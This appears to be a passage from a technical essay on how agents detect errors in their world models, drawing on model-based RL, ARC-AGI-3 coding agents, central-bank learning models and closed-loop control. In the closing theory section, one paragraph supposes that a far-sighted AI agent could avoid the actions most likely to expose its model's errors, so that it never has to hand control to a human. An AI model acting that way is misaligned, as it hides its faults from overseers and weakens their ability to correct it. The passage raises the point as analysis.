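An alarm that compares the world model's predictions with what happens would detect nothing wrong in the agents with perfect models, even on Walker2d, where they scored 7.6. A check on the value function could easily have found the problem. In one benchmark task, the simulated rewards stayed below 10 per step and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so no true value could be much above 1,000, but the agent's estimates implied rewards of around 100 million per step.

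## Does acting on a faulty plan reveal the fault in time?

An agent that carries out a plan it has overrated will usually get a worse result than it predicted, which is evidence against its model. But this evidence can come too late to be useful. It comes sooner if the agent checks its predictions along the way, and the mistake does less harm if the agent can undo its actions.

### When the error shows

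An agent that compares every observation with its model's prediction can catch an error at the step where it occurs. If the parcel robot plans a ten-step trip and its model is clearly wrong about the third step, the robot can find out after three steps and replan from there, losing at most three steps of work.

*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) recommends short planning horizons and frequent replanning for physical robots, because small model errors can grow. Once a robot touches an object, its real movement can quickly diverge from the predicted one, even if the model is accurate over a single step. When a planner exploits an error in the model, the researchers collect more real data and retrain the model.

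Training a policy entirely inside a world model postpones testing the model against reality until deployment. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their Doom player this way. At low temperatures (settings that make the model's predictions less random), a single real game would probably have exposed the large gap between the player's scores in the model and in reality, but by then the player had finished training. Engineers who discard the world model after training also can't check its predictions step by step, because the policy only chooses actions. They can compare only the final score with the one the model predicted.

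The timing is worst when the agent can't undo its first faulty step. Suppose the robot's model gives the bridge no chance of collapsing, but the bridge actually collapses on 1% of crossings and destroys the robot. The model gives a safe crossing a probability of 100%, and the true probability is 99%, so each safe crossing slightly favours the false model. The robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 crossings, and if it does, its record favours the false model by 2.7 to 1. The expected evidence against the model is infinite for each crossing, but all of it comes from the collapse that destroys the robot.

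A step-by-step check can help here only if an observation contradicts the model before the bridge gives way. If the model predicts a steady bridge but the bridge sways first, the robot may still have time to turn back.

### Comparing predicted and actual returns

The simplest check on a finished plan compares totals. If the model predicts a return of *V̂*(π) for policy π, and the agent collects a return of *R* by following it, the gap is

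$$G=\hat V(\pi)-R$$

An alarm based on this gap goes off when *G* exceeds a threshold.

The threshold has to allow for the optimizer's curse. Suppose the robot again has ten equally good routes to choose from and estimates their values with a standard error of 1. It takes the route with the highest estimate and measures its value over several trips, also with a standard error of 1. For a route picked at random, the estimate would exceed the measured value by more than 2.3 only 5% of the time. For the route with the highest estimate, this happens about 25% of the time, and with 100 routes to choose from, more than half the time.

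With ten routes, engineers would have to raise the threshold to about 3.5 to bring false alarms back to 5%, and the alarm would then miss more of the serious errors. The right threshold depends on how many options the planner compared and how noisy its estimates were.

A plan's overall success rate can also match the prediction when the success rates of its steps don't. Suppose a robot's delivery trip crosses a bridge and then follows a lane. The model gives the bridge a 90% chance of success and the lane 50%, but the true figures are the other way round. The chance of completing the trip is 45% either way, so no number of delivery totals will reveal the error. A record of each leg provides about 0.7 nats of evidence per trip, enough to reach odds of 100 to 1 against the model's figures in about seven trips. The error starts to matter when the robot gets a job that uses only one of the legs.

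Even an exact measurement of the gap covers only part of what a faulty model can cost. Let π̂ be the policy the agent chose and π′ a better one, with *V* for true expected returns and *V̂* for predicted ones. The loss from choosing π̂ is

$$V(\pi')-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi')-\hat V(\pi')\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi')-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The last bracket is the expected gap, which the agent can estimate by following π̂. The middle bracket is positive only if the planner failed to find the best policy in the model. The first bracket is the amount by which the model underestimates the better policy's value, and the agent may learn nothing about that if it only follows π̂.

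### Refitting the model after every plan

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that gathers data on both the chosen policy and better ones. *System identification* is the control engineers' term for fitting a model to a system's recorded behaviour. It is *agnostic* if it doesn't assume that the true system is among the candidate models. The method extends DAgger from imitation to world models:

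1. Find a good policy in the current model.
2. Collect new data from the real system. Half comes from running that policy, and half from a fixed *exploration distribution*, such as the situations and actions in an expert's demonstrations.
3. Add the new data to all the earlier data and refit the model.
4. Go back to step 1.

Ross and Bagnell prove that the best policy found this way does nearly as well as any comparison policy π′ that the exploration data cover well. They count costs, but in terms of reward the guarantee is

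$$V(\text{best policy found})\;\ge\;V(\pi')-\epsilon_{\text{plan}}-c\,H\,(\epsilon_{\text{model}}+\epsilon_{\text{regret}})$$

Here *ε*<sub>plan</sub> is the planner's average shortfall from π′ inside the models. The coverage term *c* is the largest ratio, across all pairs of a situation and an action, of how often the pair occurs under π′ to how often it occurs in the exploration data. The model term *ε*<sub>model</sub> is the smallest average error that any single candidate model achieves on the pooled data. This error is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities. The term *ε*<sub>regret</sub> is how much worse the successive models fit than that candidate, and it shrinks to zero over the rounds with a suitable learning algorithm.

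The factor *H* grows with the square of the effective horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and an effective horizon of 100 steps, an agent can earn at most 100, and *H* is 9,900. Even if the exploration data match π′ perfectly, so that *c* is 1, an average model error of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 9.9. An error of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 99, which is nearly everything the agent could earn.

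If engineers collect all their data before planning, the corresponding bound has an extra term that depends on how well the data cover the final policy. They can't know this term in advance, and it can be extremely large if the policy leads to situations where they have little data. Running each new policy and adding the resulting data removes the term.

The guarantee still requires a good planner. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* shows that the method may perform poorly with a suboptimal one. The method also needs a known reward function, exploration data that cover a good policy, and at least one candidate model that fits the pooled data well.

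Ross and Bagnell point out that if the method doesn't find a good policy, no candidate model fits the pooled data well. A poor fit could therefore signal that the list of candidates is inadequate. It would be easy to detect in a deterministic system, where any prediction error comes from the model. In a noisy system, even the true model makes uncertain predictions, so engineers would need to know how much error to expect from the noise alone.

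The experiments used a simulated helicopter and linear models. In one task, the helicopter had to hover with controls that took effect one step late, a delay that none of the candidate models could represent. The iterative method learned to hover well with all three kinds of exploration data that Ross and Bagnell tried. Collecting the data in advance worked with only one kind in each hovering task. An earlier method, which used expert data only in the first round, improved for a while and then levelled off.

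The guarantee also covers the average result over all rounds, so a crash in the third round counts as one poor result among many, provided that a working helicopter is available to continue training. In the hovering tasks, Ross and Bagnell cut off training flights that strayed too far, since the helicopter would have needed to recover from there.

### Agents that write their model as a program

Several agents from 2026 run a similar loop in the games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has several levels, and every action counts towards the score. If people typically need *h* actions for a level and an agent completes it in *a*, the agent scores 100 × (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to 115. An agent that needs twice as many actions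 as people typically do scores 25. Later levels have more weight, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100.

In these agents, a language model writes the world model as a Python program. The loop has four steps:

1. **Replay.** The agent runs the program on the moves it has made so far and compares the predictions with what it saw.
2. **Simulate.** It searches the program for a sequence of moves that completes the level.
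3. **Act.** It makes the moves in the real game, compares each result with the prediction, and stops at the first mismatch.
4. **Repair.** It edits the program until the program reproduces the whole record, including the mismatch, and then plans again.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early version. Its instructions told the agent to fix any mismatch between prediction and observation before continuing, although the agent could bypass the program that compared them. In *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026), the agent collects a few related observations after a mismatch before repairing its model. It also tallies how each type of object responds to each action, which directs it towards interactions it has rarely tried. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compares an agent that is free to decide whether to write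 a program at all with other arrangements.

The table shows their scores on the 25 public games as of around mid-2026. Newer models have since beaten most of these scores.

| System | First released | Language model | Score | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable World Models | May | GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 8 |
| Executable World Models | May | GPT-5.5 | 58.1 | 15 |
| OPINE-World | July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4 | 20 |
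| OPINE-World | July | GPT-5.5 | 84.3 | 21 |
| Tycho | July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.5 | 21 |
| Tycho | July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 25 |
| Tycho | July | Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 25 |

Rodionov had no clean test of which components mattered, and results varied a lot between runs. The agent's failures may have come from committing to a wrong model too early and continuing to refine it. According to Lehmann and colleagues, Rodionov later compared several versions of the agent, and the one with fixed verification came first in all four settings but used the most resources.

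### Consistent with the past

Replaying the record can show that a program is consistent with past moves, but not that it is right about untried ones. For example, one of the games, tu93, has a hidden limit on the number of moves and displays what remains as a bar of 64 cells. After one move the bar shows 63 cells, which fits any limit from 43 to 127. A program that assumed a limit of 127 would reproduce this record and might plan a route of 100 moves, although the true limit is 50. After a second move the bar shows 61 cells, which narrows the range to between 43 and 51.

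Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that replay gives no guarantee about objects the agent has never visited. When they removed the tally that guides exploration, the agent gathered less evidence and the score with Opus 4.8 fell from 78.4 to 58.2. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the agent found 449 distinct effects of its actions without the tally and 920 with it. Yet the programs written without the tally correctly modelled 96.4% of the effects that version had found, so checking them against its own record would have revealed little of what it was missing.

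Lehmann and colleagues also found that accuracy and success can diverge. They ran four versions of their agent with Opus 4.8. One had no program. In another, the agent wrote the program itself when it chose to. In the other two, a separate helper wrote the program, either when the agent asked or automatically after a failed check. The table shows the results, including the accuracy of the program available before each move.

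| Version | Score | Levels completed (of 183) | Ordinary moves predicted correctly | Level completions predicted | Deaths predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 79.1 | 157 | – | – | – |
| Agent writes it | 85.4 | 162 | 13.9% | 21.1% | 0 of 12 |
| Helper, on request | 88.5 | 166 | 16.2% | 20.0% | 0 of 6 |
| Helper, automatic repair | 83.1 | 162 | 88.1% | 77.7% | 0 of 4 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs but scored lower than the other two versions that used a program. Each version had only one run, and the differences among those three could depend on the particular mix of games. The accuracy figures also leave out moves for which the program didn't run, about half of all moves under automatic repair. Still, the results give no sign that fixing every mismatch leads to better play.

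A program can also predict every move correctly and still be wrong about the goal. In a game called sk48, the helper repeatedly reported that its program reproduced everything the agent had seen. But the agent had never completed a level, so it had to guess what counted as success. For each guess in turn, it planned a long route and followed it. The movements could match the predictions all the way, and the error showed only at the end, when the level didn't finish. The agent used 314 actions without completing a level.

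In tu93, by contrast, a step-by-step check caught an error that the outcome had concealed. The program predicted that the player could safely enter a cell occupied by a patrol because the patrol would move away. The move was safe only because the contact destroyed the patrol. The agent would have kept the wrong rule if it had checked only whether it survived, but it compared the grids, corrected the rule, and found a 12-move route that completed the level.

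### Where the benchmark stood by November

Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison in November with four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Every version of the agent now averaged between 98.7 and 100, including the versions with no program. Writing a program still reduced the number of actions the GPT models used, by 2–6%. The Claude models almost never wrote one unless the system started the process automatically. When it did, they used 6–14% fewer actions than without it, at roughly three times the cost.

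In the new runs with automatic repair, between a quarter and just over a third of plans ended after an observation contradicted the program. But 31–45% of the plans that completed a level had also been contradicted along the way. In those cases, the helper repaired the program and the agent carried on with the same moves. A mismatch proves that the program is wrong somewhere, but the plan is often still good. Calling a human at every mismatch would interrupt many plans that were going to succeed.

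Scores on games that the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish rose just as fast. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI score on them was 0.51%. *ARC Prize's OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that the model scored 62.7% with a minimal interface and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. By 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with the minimal interface, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the one that preserves reasoning. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra tools for writing code, the model wrote a program for the game tu93 to check its predictions against what it observed.

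### What carries over from games that can restart

This kind of self-check is unusually easy in ARC-AGI-3 because its games are deterministic, so a single wrong prediction proves that a program is wrong. In a noisy world, an agent needs repeated evidence. The robot with the overrated bridge lost about three parcels while collecting enough evidence to drop its model.

The agents also see the grid exactly. A physical robot's sensors are imprecise, so its check has to tolerate small mismatches, and that tolerance also hides small errors in the model. Courtis and colleagues say their method would need significant extensions for random or continuous environments. ARC Prize also cautions that games with fixed rules and goals don't represent the complexity of the real world.

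The biggest difference is that a player who dies can start the level again. Suppose people typically need 40 actions for a level, and an agent dies after 20. Restarting takes one action. If the agent then completes the level in 40 more, it has used 61 in total and scores 43 for the level instead of 100. It keeps its record of the fatal move and can use that record for the rest of the game.

In the first study by Lehmann and colleagues, the programs running when the agent made a fatal move predicted none of the 22 deaths. Without those restarts, each run with a death would have ended at the first one.

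## What happens when an agent tests its model and changes course after a failed test?

When a game-playing agent repairs its program after a wrong prediction, the rules of the game stay the same. In many other settings, an agent that changes its model also changes its behaviour, so its next test uses different data. Economists have analysed this loop in detail, starting with the case of a central bank that never tests its model.

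### A central bank that misreads its own data

In *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999), the economist Thomas Sargent studied a bank that sets a target for inflation each period. The bank wants both unemployment *u* and inflation π to be low, so it tries to minimise the average of *u*² + π². It believes that higher inflation buys lower unemployment, a relationship that economists call a Phillips curve:

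$$u=\gamma_0+\gamma_1\pi$$

The bank estimates the two coefficients by regression, giving recent data more weight than old data.

In the true economy, the public anticipates the target, and only surprise inflation affects unemployment:

$$u=u^*-\theta(\pi-x)+\text{shock}$$

Here *x* is the target and *u*\* is the "natural" rate of unemployment. Actual inflation is the target plus a random error. Raising the target does not lower unemployment, so the best target is zero.

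Suppose *u*\* is 5% and θ is 1. If the bank aims for 5% inflation, actual inflation varies around 5%, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The regression estimates this slope and, extended to zero inflation, predicts 10% unemployment. The bank therefore expects a loss of 100 at zero inflation and 50 at its current target, the lowest loss on its line. Unemployment would actually stay at 5% with zero inflation, and the loss would be 25. These losses leave out the effect of the shocks, which is the same for every target.

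The 5% target is thus a self-confirming equilibrium, because the bank's forecasts are right on average for the only target it uses. The bank also tends to return to that target. If it starts at zero and collects enough data, its regression leads it to set a target of 2.5%. Data from that target lead it to 3.75%, and so on towards 5%.

The bank doesn't keep inflation at 5% for ever, because its estimates keep changing as it discounts old data. Occasionally, surprise inflation coincides with high unemployment for several periods. The estimated trade-off weakens, so the bank lowers its target. The public expects this, so unemployment doesn't rise, and the bank now has data in which inflation fell without higher unemployment. The estimated trade-off weakens further, the bank lowers the target again, and inflation soon reaches zero, a process economists call an *escape*.

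Once the target settles at zero, only the surprises vary. The bank rediscovers the old correlation, and inflation climbs back towards 5%.

### Four ways for the bank to learn

Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, asked whether the bank would do better if it doubted its model. They simulated four procedures with the same sequence of shocks. Two of the procedures add a rival model, in which unemployment varies randomly around a fixed level whatever the inflation rate. Under this model, the best target is always zero.

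| Procedure | What the bank does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Keeps re-estimating its Phillips curve | Inflation climbs to 5%, sometimes escapes to zero, and climbs again |
| t-test | Sets the target to zero unless the data show a correlation | Almost the same, with a slightly slower return to 5% |
| Bayesian averaging | Gives each model a probability and averages the two recommended targets | The bank ends up trusting the Phillips curve |
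| Testing and switching | Uses one model until it fails a test, then picks again | Inflation escapes to zero and stays there |

The t-test doesn't help because inflation and unemployment really are correlated. The test correctly detects this, but the bank wrongly concludes that it can exploit the correlation.

Bayesian averaging also fails, because it gives more weight to the Phillips curve, which fits the data better but leads to a worse choice of target. The rival model leads to the right choice but leaves out the effect of surprise inflation. If the two kinds of shock are equally large, surprises cause half of the variation in unemployment around its natural rate, and only the Phillips curve predicts that half.

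The procedure that worked has four steps:

1. The bank updates the coefficients of both models with each new observation.
2. It measures how strongly the latest forecast error pushes the coefficients of the model in use, compared with the usual size of such pushes, and keeps a running average.
3. It continues with that model while the average stays below a threshold.
4. If the average crosses the threshold, it picks a model at random, favouring models with a better forecasting record. It may pick the same one again.

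The threshold starts high for a newly chosen model because its coefficients still reflect data from when the bank used the other model. It then falls as the new model gets more time to adapt.

In the simulation, the bank starts with the Phillips curve and a 5% target. When chance sets off an escape, the coefficients move much faster than usual and the model fails the test. In Cho and Kasa's plot of one long run, the test statistic reaches about 16 during escapes, compared with a conventional cut-off of about 6. The bank then switches to the rival model and keeps the target at zero.

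The test had nothing to detect while the bank kept its target at 5%. It reacted only after unlucky shocks led the bank to try lower targets.

### Why a model that shapes its own data is hard to reject

Cho and Kasa explain that, given time, the coefficients of each of the bank's models settle at values that fit the data the model generates. At those values, the model passes the test even if it is wrong. It fails only when chance pushes the estimates far from those values, so Cho and Kasa describe rejections as a kind of false alarm. The bank ends up spending most of its time with the model that produces the fewest false alarms.

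They estimate the average time between rejections as

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,e^{V/\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the weight of the newest observation and *V* measures how unlikely a chain of shocks must be to push the estimates out of equilibrium. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives about 105 periods for the Phillips curve and 300,000 for the rival. If a period is a month, that is nine years against 25,000 years.

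A bank that chose between the two models at random after each rejection would use the rival 99.97% of the time, and one that picked the rival only one time in ten would still use it 99.7% of the time. So how the bank picks a replacement hardly matters, provided every model has some chance. These estimates are rough, because escapes in the simulations were rarer than the formula predicts, and Cho and Kasa note that the formula may need a smaller ε to be accurate.

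A model tends to last longer if the bank's beliefs have little influence on the data. Under one model, when the bank lowers its estimate of the trade-off, it also lowers its target, and the resulting data support the lower estimate, so little corrects the estimate afterward. Under the rival model, the target is always zero, so a chance change in the estimate doesn't affect the data, and later observations correct it.

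Precise estimates also make a model last longer because they fluctuate less. Neither property requires the model to be true, and Cho and Kasa give an example in which testing favours the worse of two models. The bank again has two versions of the Phillips curve. The "Classical" version predicts unemployment from inflation, and the "Keynesian" version predicts inflation from unemployment. Both leave out the public's expectations, but the Keynesian version also gets the direction of influence wrong and underestimates how much the bank could lower inflation for each point of unemployment.

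With the same numbers as before and equally large shocks, the Classical version leads to 5% inflation and the Keynesian version to 10%. Unemployment averages 5% in both, so the losses are 50 and 125. But the Keynesian version fails the test far less often, because unemployment has twice the variance of inflation, which makes the Keynesian slope easier to estimate precisely.

A bank that compared the losses under the two models would choose the Classical version. Its more frequent escapes would even count in its favour, because they lead to low inflation. Cho and Kasa suspect that adding the model with no trade-off would again lead the bank to zero inflation, but they didn't test this.

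### Comparing a model with the truth

Cho and Kasa's test needs only the current model and the data. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studied an agent that compares its model with a rival. The agent calculates the *Bayes factor*,

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\text{likelihood of the whole record under the rival}}{\text{likelihood of the whole record under the current model}}$$

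Each model can have several settings, such as different levels of demand, and its likelihood is an average over them, weighted by their prior probabilities. The agent switches to the rival model if the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold α, and switches back if the factor later falls below 1/α.

This kind of comparison can miss errors that a test against the data alone would catch. For example, the earlier seller, who expected to sell 8 units at $4 but sold 11, would keep its model if the only rival model predicted 16.

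We might expect this problem to disappear if the rival were the true model. Ba proves that a wrong model can survive even then. It has a positive chance of surviving against any rival, however much data the agent collects, under two conditions:

1. The model has a self-confirming equilibrium that is stable enough for an agent using only this model to have some chance of reaching it and staying there.
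2. The agent's prior gives the settings that support such equilibria a total probability above 1/α.

In Ba's example, an artist chooses an effort level of 0, 1 or 2. Average sales are (effort + talent) × demand, and effort costs 0, 1.5 or 5. The artist's talent is 1 and demand is 2, but the artist has to infer demand from sales.

Suppose the artist is overconfident and sure their talent is 2. Sales are disappointing, so the artist blames weak demand and works less. At zero effort, average sales are 2, which an artist with a talent of 2 would expect if demand were 1.

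| Effort | True average profit | Profit the artist predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |

Zero effort looks best to the artist, and sales at zero effort match the model's prediction exactly. The artist loses half a unit of profit per period because the model underrates an effort level that they no longer try.

The artist's prior can keep the true model from ever displacing this one. Suppose the prior gives a demand of 1 a probability of 5%. If the artist makes no effort, that setting predicts sales exactly as well as the true model does. The likelihood of the artist's whole model is then at least 5% of the true model's, so the Bayes factor in favor of the true model can't exceed 20 and can't reach a threshold of 100. If the prior gave that setting only 0.5%, the Bayes factor could rise as high as 200, and the artist might switch before settling on the false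 explanation.

An underconfident artist, who is sure that their talent is 0, never settles on one effort level. At effort 1, sales average 4, so the artist infers a demand of 4 and effort 2 looks best. At effort 2, sales average 6, so the artist infers a demand of 3 and effort 1 looks best. No single level of demand explains both results, so evidence for the true model keeps growing. If sales vary with a standard deviation of one and the artist considers a fine range of demand levels, they end up choosing effort 2 in about one period in five. The evidence for the true model then grows by about 0.2 nats per period, enough to reach odds of 100 to 1 in about 23 periods. A higher threshold would delay the switch to the true model but not prevent it.

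In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), Ba finds the same asymmetry among investors. Extreme pessimists never find out that they are wrong because they stay out of the market, while extreme optimists trade and learn.

The second condition can favour a simple wrong model over a complicated correct one. If a wrong model has only two settings, a self-confirming setting can easily start with a probability of 50%. If the correct model has a thousand settings, the true setting may start with only 0.1%. The agent could then abandon the correct model for a rival early on, when chance has a large influence on the record. Lowering the threshold makes it easier for the agent to leave a wrong model, but also makes it easier for noise to move the agent from the correct model to a wrong one, where it may get stuck.

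### Growing more cautious instead of switching

An agent that distrusts its models may have no better one to switch to. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studied an agent that keeps its list of models and updates their weights by Bayes' rule, but acts more cautiously when even the best of them fits poorly. It values an action *a* at

$$\sum_q \mu(q)\,\min_p\Big[\mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big]$$

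where μ(*q*) is the weight of model *q* and *u*(*a*) is the reward. For each model, we can picture an opponent who replaces the predicted distribution *q* with a less favourable one, *p*, but pays a penalty that grows with the divergence between them. The number λ is the agent's *concern*. With λ near zero, the penalty is so heavy that the agent in effect trusts its models. With a very large λ, it judges each action by almost the worst outcome that its models allow.

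The concern depends on the record so far:

$$\lambda_t=\frac{1}{c\,t}\,\ln\frac{\text{best likelihood among a wide set of alternatives}}{\text{best likelihood among the agent's models}}$$

The logarithm is the total evidence against the agent's best model, and dividing it by the number of steps *t* gives the average per step. The constant *c* sets how strongly the agent reacts, and smaller values make it more cautious.

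Lanzani uses the example of a bettor to show why caution is needed. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, but one of the bettor's two models puts the chance of heads at 90% and the other puts it at 40%. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong bet loses 1, and not betting earns 0. The 40% model fits the tosses better, so an ordinary Bayesian bettor settles on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss indefinitely.

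After many tosses, the average evidence against the 40% model is about 0.081 nats per toss. With *c* at 0.1, the bettor's concern is 0.81, which lowers the value of betting on tails from 0.2 to −0.19. The bettor stops betting and so stops losing money. With *c* above 0.2, the concern would be too weak to stop the bettor from betting on tails.

### Lenient, demanding and sophisticated agents

Lanzani distinguishes three types of agent by how their concern changes as evidence accumulates. A *statistically sophisticated* agent uses the rule above. A *lenient* agent attributes too much of the misfit to chance, so its concern becomes negligible compared with the average evidence per step. A *demanding* agent expects even short records to match its models closely, so its concern grows without limit relative to that average.

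The table shows one rule of each type applied to the bettor after 10,000 tosses, when the total evidence against the best model is about 811 nats.

| Type | Concern is total evidence divided by | Concern | Long-run behaviour, if it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | *t*<sup>1.5</sup> | 0.0008 | Trusts the model that fits best (a Berk-Nash equilibrium) |
| Sophisticated | 0.1 × *t* | 0.81 | Is cautious in proportion to the remaining misfit |
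| Demanding | √*t* | 8.1 | Judges each action by the worst outcome its models allow |

The last column applies to agents whose models don't fit the results of the action they settle on. Two properties distinguish the sophisticated type. The first is *safety*, which means that in the long run the agent should earn at least about as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the outcomes. The lenient bettor isn't safe, because it loses 0.2 per toss when it could guarantee 0 by staying out.

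The other property is *consistency*, which requires an agent with a nearly correct model to earn nearly as much as the best action would. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the bettor's only model puts the figure at 89%. Under the demanding rule in the table, the bettor refuses to bet on heads after about 16 million tosses because this small error has raised its concern so much. The sophisticated bettor's concern stays near 0.005, and it keeps betting.

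Lanzani proves that the sophisticated rule, with a suitable *c*, achieves both properties to any chosen accuracy in a broad class of problems. In some of those problems, no lenient or demanding rule achieves both. The suitable *c* varies from problem to problem.

The proof requires that the same model fit best whatever the agent does. The bettor meets this condition because the coin lands the same way whether or not anyone bets. An agent that sees only the results of its own choices may not meet the condition. If its models fit the results of its usual action perfectly, its concern that they are wrong falls to zero, and it can settle in a self-confirming equilibrium.

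Extra caution can also make a mistake worse. Lanzani describes a buyer who bids for goods whose quality only the sellers know. The buyer doesn't realise that higher bids attract better goods, and so bids too low. The buyer's model fits poorly, which makes trading look riskier. Bidding zero then becomes more attractive because it avoids all risk. In other problems, caution reduces the error. People who treat a progressive income tax as a flat rate work more than is best for them, and concern about their model's poor fit leads them to work less.

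### How caution and boldness can alternate

A sophisticated agent may never settle on one action. Lanzani shows this with another central bank, which chooses between a conservative and an aggressive policy. The bank's model is correct for the conservative policy, but it misses the fact that the aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. The bank then goes through a cycle:

1. Under the conservative policy, the model predicts well and the average misfit falls.
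2. The bank's concern fades until the aggressive policy looks better.
3. The aggressive policy produces swings in inflation that the model doesn't explain.
4. The concern rises, and the bank returns to the conservative policy.

Lanzani proves that if *c* is small enough, the bank in this example can't keep either policy forever. If the share of time it spends on each policy converges, the resulting concern must make the two policies look equally good. The switches happen at random times, and near this point the bank has little to gain from predicting them or breaking the cycle.

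We can follow such a cycle with a parcel robot. Suppose the road always earns 0.6, while the bridge earns 1 for a successful crossing and 0 for a failure. The robot's only model gives the bridge a 90% chance of success, but the true figure is 50%. For a single model, the minimum in Lanzani's criterion equals

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\big(0.9\,e^{-\lambda}+0.1\big)$$

This is close to 0.9 when λ is near zero and falls to 0.6 when λ reaches 3.4. The robot therefore crosses if its concern is below 3.4 and takes the road otherwise.

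Let *c* be 0.05, and suppose the robot's operators have it start with ten bridge crossings, five of which fail. The total evidence against its model is then 5.1 nats and its concern is 10.2, so it takes the road. The road trips go exactly as predicted, so they leave the total unchanged but lower the average per trip. After 20 of them, the average has fallen to a third of its earlier value and the concern to 3.4, so the robot tries the bridge again. It goes back to the road for about nine trips if that crossing fails, and crosses again straight away if it succeeds.

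In the long run, the robot crosses on about one trip in three and earns an average of 0.57, a little less than the 0.6 it would earn by always taking the road. A smaller *c* would make crossings rarer. If the true success rate were 70%, the misfit would be small enough that the concern would stay at about 3.1 even if the robot always crossed. The robot would keep using the bridge, which would then be the better route.

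The robot's concern fades because the average gives every trip equal weight, even though its model has not improved and still puts the bridge at 90%. An alarm based on the overall average prediction error has the same weakness, because a cautious agent can lower the average by repeating actions its model already predicts well.

### What the theory assumes about the agent

These results come from simple agents in stable settings. In the models Ba and Lanzani analyse, an outcome depends only on the current action, and its probabilities never change. Cho and Kasa let outcomes depend on the past too, but assume that the data settle into a steady pattern under each model. A robot that moves through new places, or an AI agent that edits files it will work with later, may never return to the same situation.

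The long-run guarantees also hold only if the agent survives its mistakes. Returning to the bridge makes sense for Lanzani's robot if a failed crossing loses one parcel, but not if it destroys the robot. Both Ba and Lanzani exclude models that assign zero probability to something that can happen, so their theories don't cover the earlier robot whose model ruled out a bridge collapse.

Another assumption is that the agent can calculate how probable its whole record is under each model. That is easy for a regression with two coefficients, but many AI systems have world models that produce images or text without giving exact probabilities for them. The agent also needs alternatives to compare its models with, and someone has to decide which ones to include. Lanzani points out that a completely unrestricted comparison is useless when outcomes are continuous, because a distribution that puts all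 its probability on the observed values always fits infinitely better than any continuous model.

The tests also need a well-chosen threshold. Cho and Kasa assume that the bank's threshold is high enough to make rejections rare, but they acknowledge that finding the best one would take detailed knowledge of how each model behaves over time. They doubt that real policymakers have this knowledge, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment would have even less.

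None of these agents takes its own test into account when it plans. Ba's agent may look ahead when it chooses actions, but it assumes it will never switch models, so it doesn't experiment to find out which model is better. Lanzani's agent considers only the current period. An AI agent that plans further ahead could foresee that a failed test would make it change its model or hand control to a human. If it expected to earn less reward afterwards, it would have a reason to avoid the actions most likely to expose its errors.

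## Can deliberate probing expose hidden errors, and what does it risk?

A *probe* is an action that an agent takes partly or wholly to test its model. None of the agents in the last section uses probes. Control engineers have studied probes since the 1960s, because a controller that works well can hide large errors in its model.

### Why steady control hides the model

Suppose a controller tries to keep a drone at a fixed height. Let *y* be the drone's distance from that height and *u* the correction the controller applies. One step later, the distance is

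$$y'=a\,y+b\,u+\text{noise}$$

where *a* is the share of the deviation that carries over and *b* is the strength of the correction. The controller doesn't know *a* or *b*, and it follows the fixed rule *u* = −*ky*. Substituting the rule gives *y*′ = (*a* − *bk*)*y* + noise, so the data depend only on *a* − *bk*.

With *k* at 0.7, the pair *a* = 1.2, *b* = 1 and the pair *a* = 1.9, *b* = 2 both give 0.5, so each deviation halves at every step. Any flight record is equally probable under both pairs, so no amount of flying at this setting can show which is true. If the operators then raise *k* to 2, the first pair gives −0.8 and deviations still die out, but the second gives −2.1, so deviations more than double at every step and the drone crashes.

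The robot that underrated the bridge got no evidence about it because it never crossed. The drone's controller acts at every step, but its corrections never vary independently of the drone's position, so it can't separate their effect from what the drone would have done anyway. Engineers call a system *closed-loop identifiable* if data from normal operation under feedback are enough to determine its model.

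The operators can tell the two pairs apart by switching between two rules. With *k* at 0.5, the first pair gives 0.7 and the second gives 0.9, so the records differ. Alternatively, the controller can add a small random input *v* to each correction. The next distance is then 0.5*y* + *bv* + noise, and the response to *v* reveals *b*.

The table shows the loss from such an input if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the first pair is correct.

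| Standard deviation of the random input | Evidence per step | Steps to reach odds of 100 to 1 | Increase in the average squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 nats | about 920 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.045 nats | about 100 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.5 nats | about 9 | 100% |

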